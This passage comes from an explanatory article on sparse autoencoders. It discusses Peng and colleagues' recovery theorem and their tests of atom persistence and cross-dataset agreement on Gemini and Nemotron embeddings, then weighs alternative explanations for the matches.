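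The guaranteed set can be small. If pᵢ falls like 1/i² and all constants are one, an SAE with 4,096 atoms is guaranteed to recover about 64 of them. If pᵢ falls like 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, the guarantee covers almost nothing unless m is close to M. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than their theorem guarantees.

They also prove a version for families in which a child feature never appears without its parent. A large enough SAE then has a separate atom for the parent and for each child, each firing on the same inputs as its feature. This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never contains nested atoms, because Dorrell's objective includes an ℓ1 penalty, which rewards merging the parent into the child. Here the SAE minimises only the reconstruction error with a fixed number of active atoms, so merging has no advantage if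 that number is large enough.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. They used about 90 million texts and two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Their TopK SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

The theory predicts that many atoms of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. Of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. More common atoms were more likely to persist. A check with different seeds on Gemini puts these numbers in context:

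| Atoms | Matched in a second SAE of the same width | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

In a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, changing only the seed changes nearly half of the atoms, as Paulo and Belrose would expect. But most of the atoms that reappear with a new seed also seem to reappear when the dictionary's width changes.

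SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Among SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on five different datasets, 26% to 59% of the atoms matched between any two. With principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of the components matched, and the median was 1%.

The remaining prediction is that general features that split in medium-sized SAEs reappear in larger ones. In the smallest Gemini SAE, one atom fired on nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048 atoms, the best atom for "a" missed most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", but with 131,072 atoms, the best atom again fired on over 90% of them. Averaged over hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the best single atom for a category was most accurate at the two largest widths.

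However, the researchers had raised k from 32 to 128 along with the width. When they used k = 128 throughout, the dip for "a" disappeared. Too tight a limit on active atoms therefore probably caused the splitting, which fits the findings of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The example shows that a general atom can coexist with its special cases, but is poor evidence that a wider dictionary brings the general atom back.

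### Other explanations for the matches

Data without any sparse features can pass the first test. Suppose, as before, that activations are spread evenly around a circle, and that each SAE learns evenly spaced atoms. Two runs with 12 atoms can place them at different angles, but each atom in one run is within 15° of an atom in the other, a cosine of at least 0.966. Similarly, each atom in a dictionary of four has a match with cosine above 0.8 in every larger dictionary, so all four persist even though the circle has no preferred directions. Such accidental matches are much less likely in thousands of dimensions, but they could arise wherever a network stores a quantity on a low-dimensional curve or surface.

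Peng and colleagues interpret such curves in the opposite way. They argue that a few atoms whose activations vary together can trace out a curve, and give examples for dates and colours. Persistence at a threshold of 0.7 is consistent with both interpretations, so a stricter test would be to check whether, as the width grows, matched atoms converge to the same direction.

Clusters in the data could also cause agreement. If the data sets contain groups of texts on the same topics, many methods would find directions towards those groups. K-means, which represents each group by its average, would be a fairer comparison than principal components, whose directions must be orthogonal. The researchers ran k-means only to compare how common the clusters and the atoms were, and did not count how many cluster centres matched between data sets.

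They also trained all their SAEs for these tests on embeddings from trained models, so the tests lack the untrained-network control that Gerasimov and colleagues used for GPT-2. A comparison between the two embedding models partly addresses this. About 11,000 atoms in the largest Gemini SAE, or 8%, had a counterpart in the largest Nemotron SAE whose activations on the same texts correlated at 0.7 or higher. Those matches can't come from the geometry of a single network, but they could still come from the texts, since both SAEs were trained on nearly the same collection.
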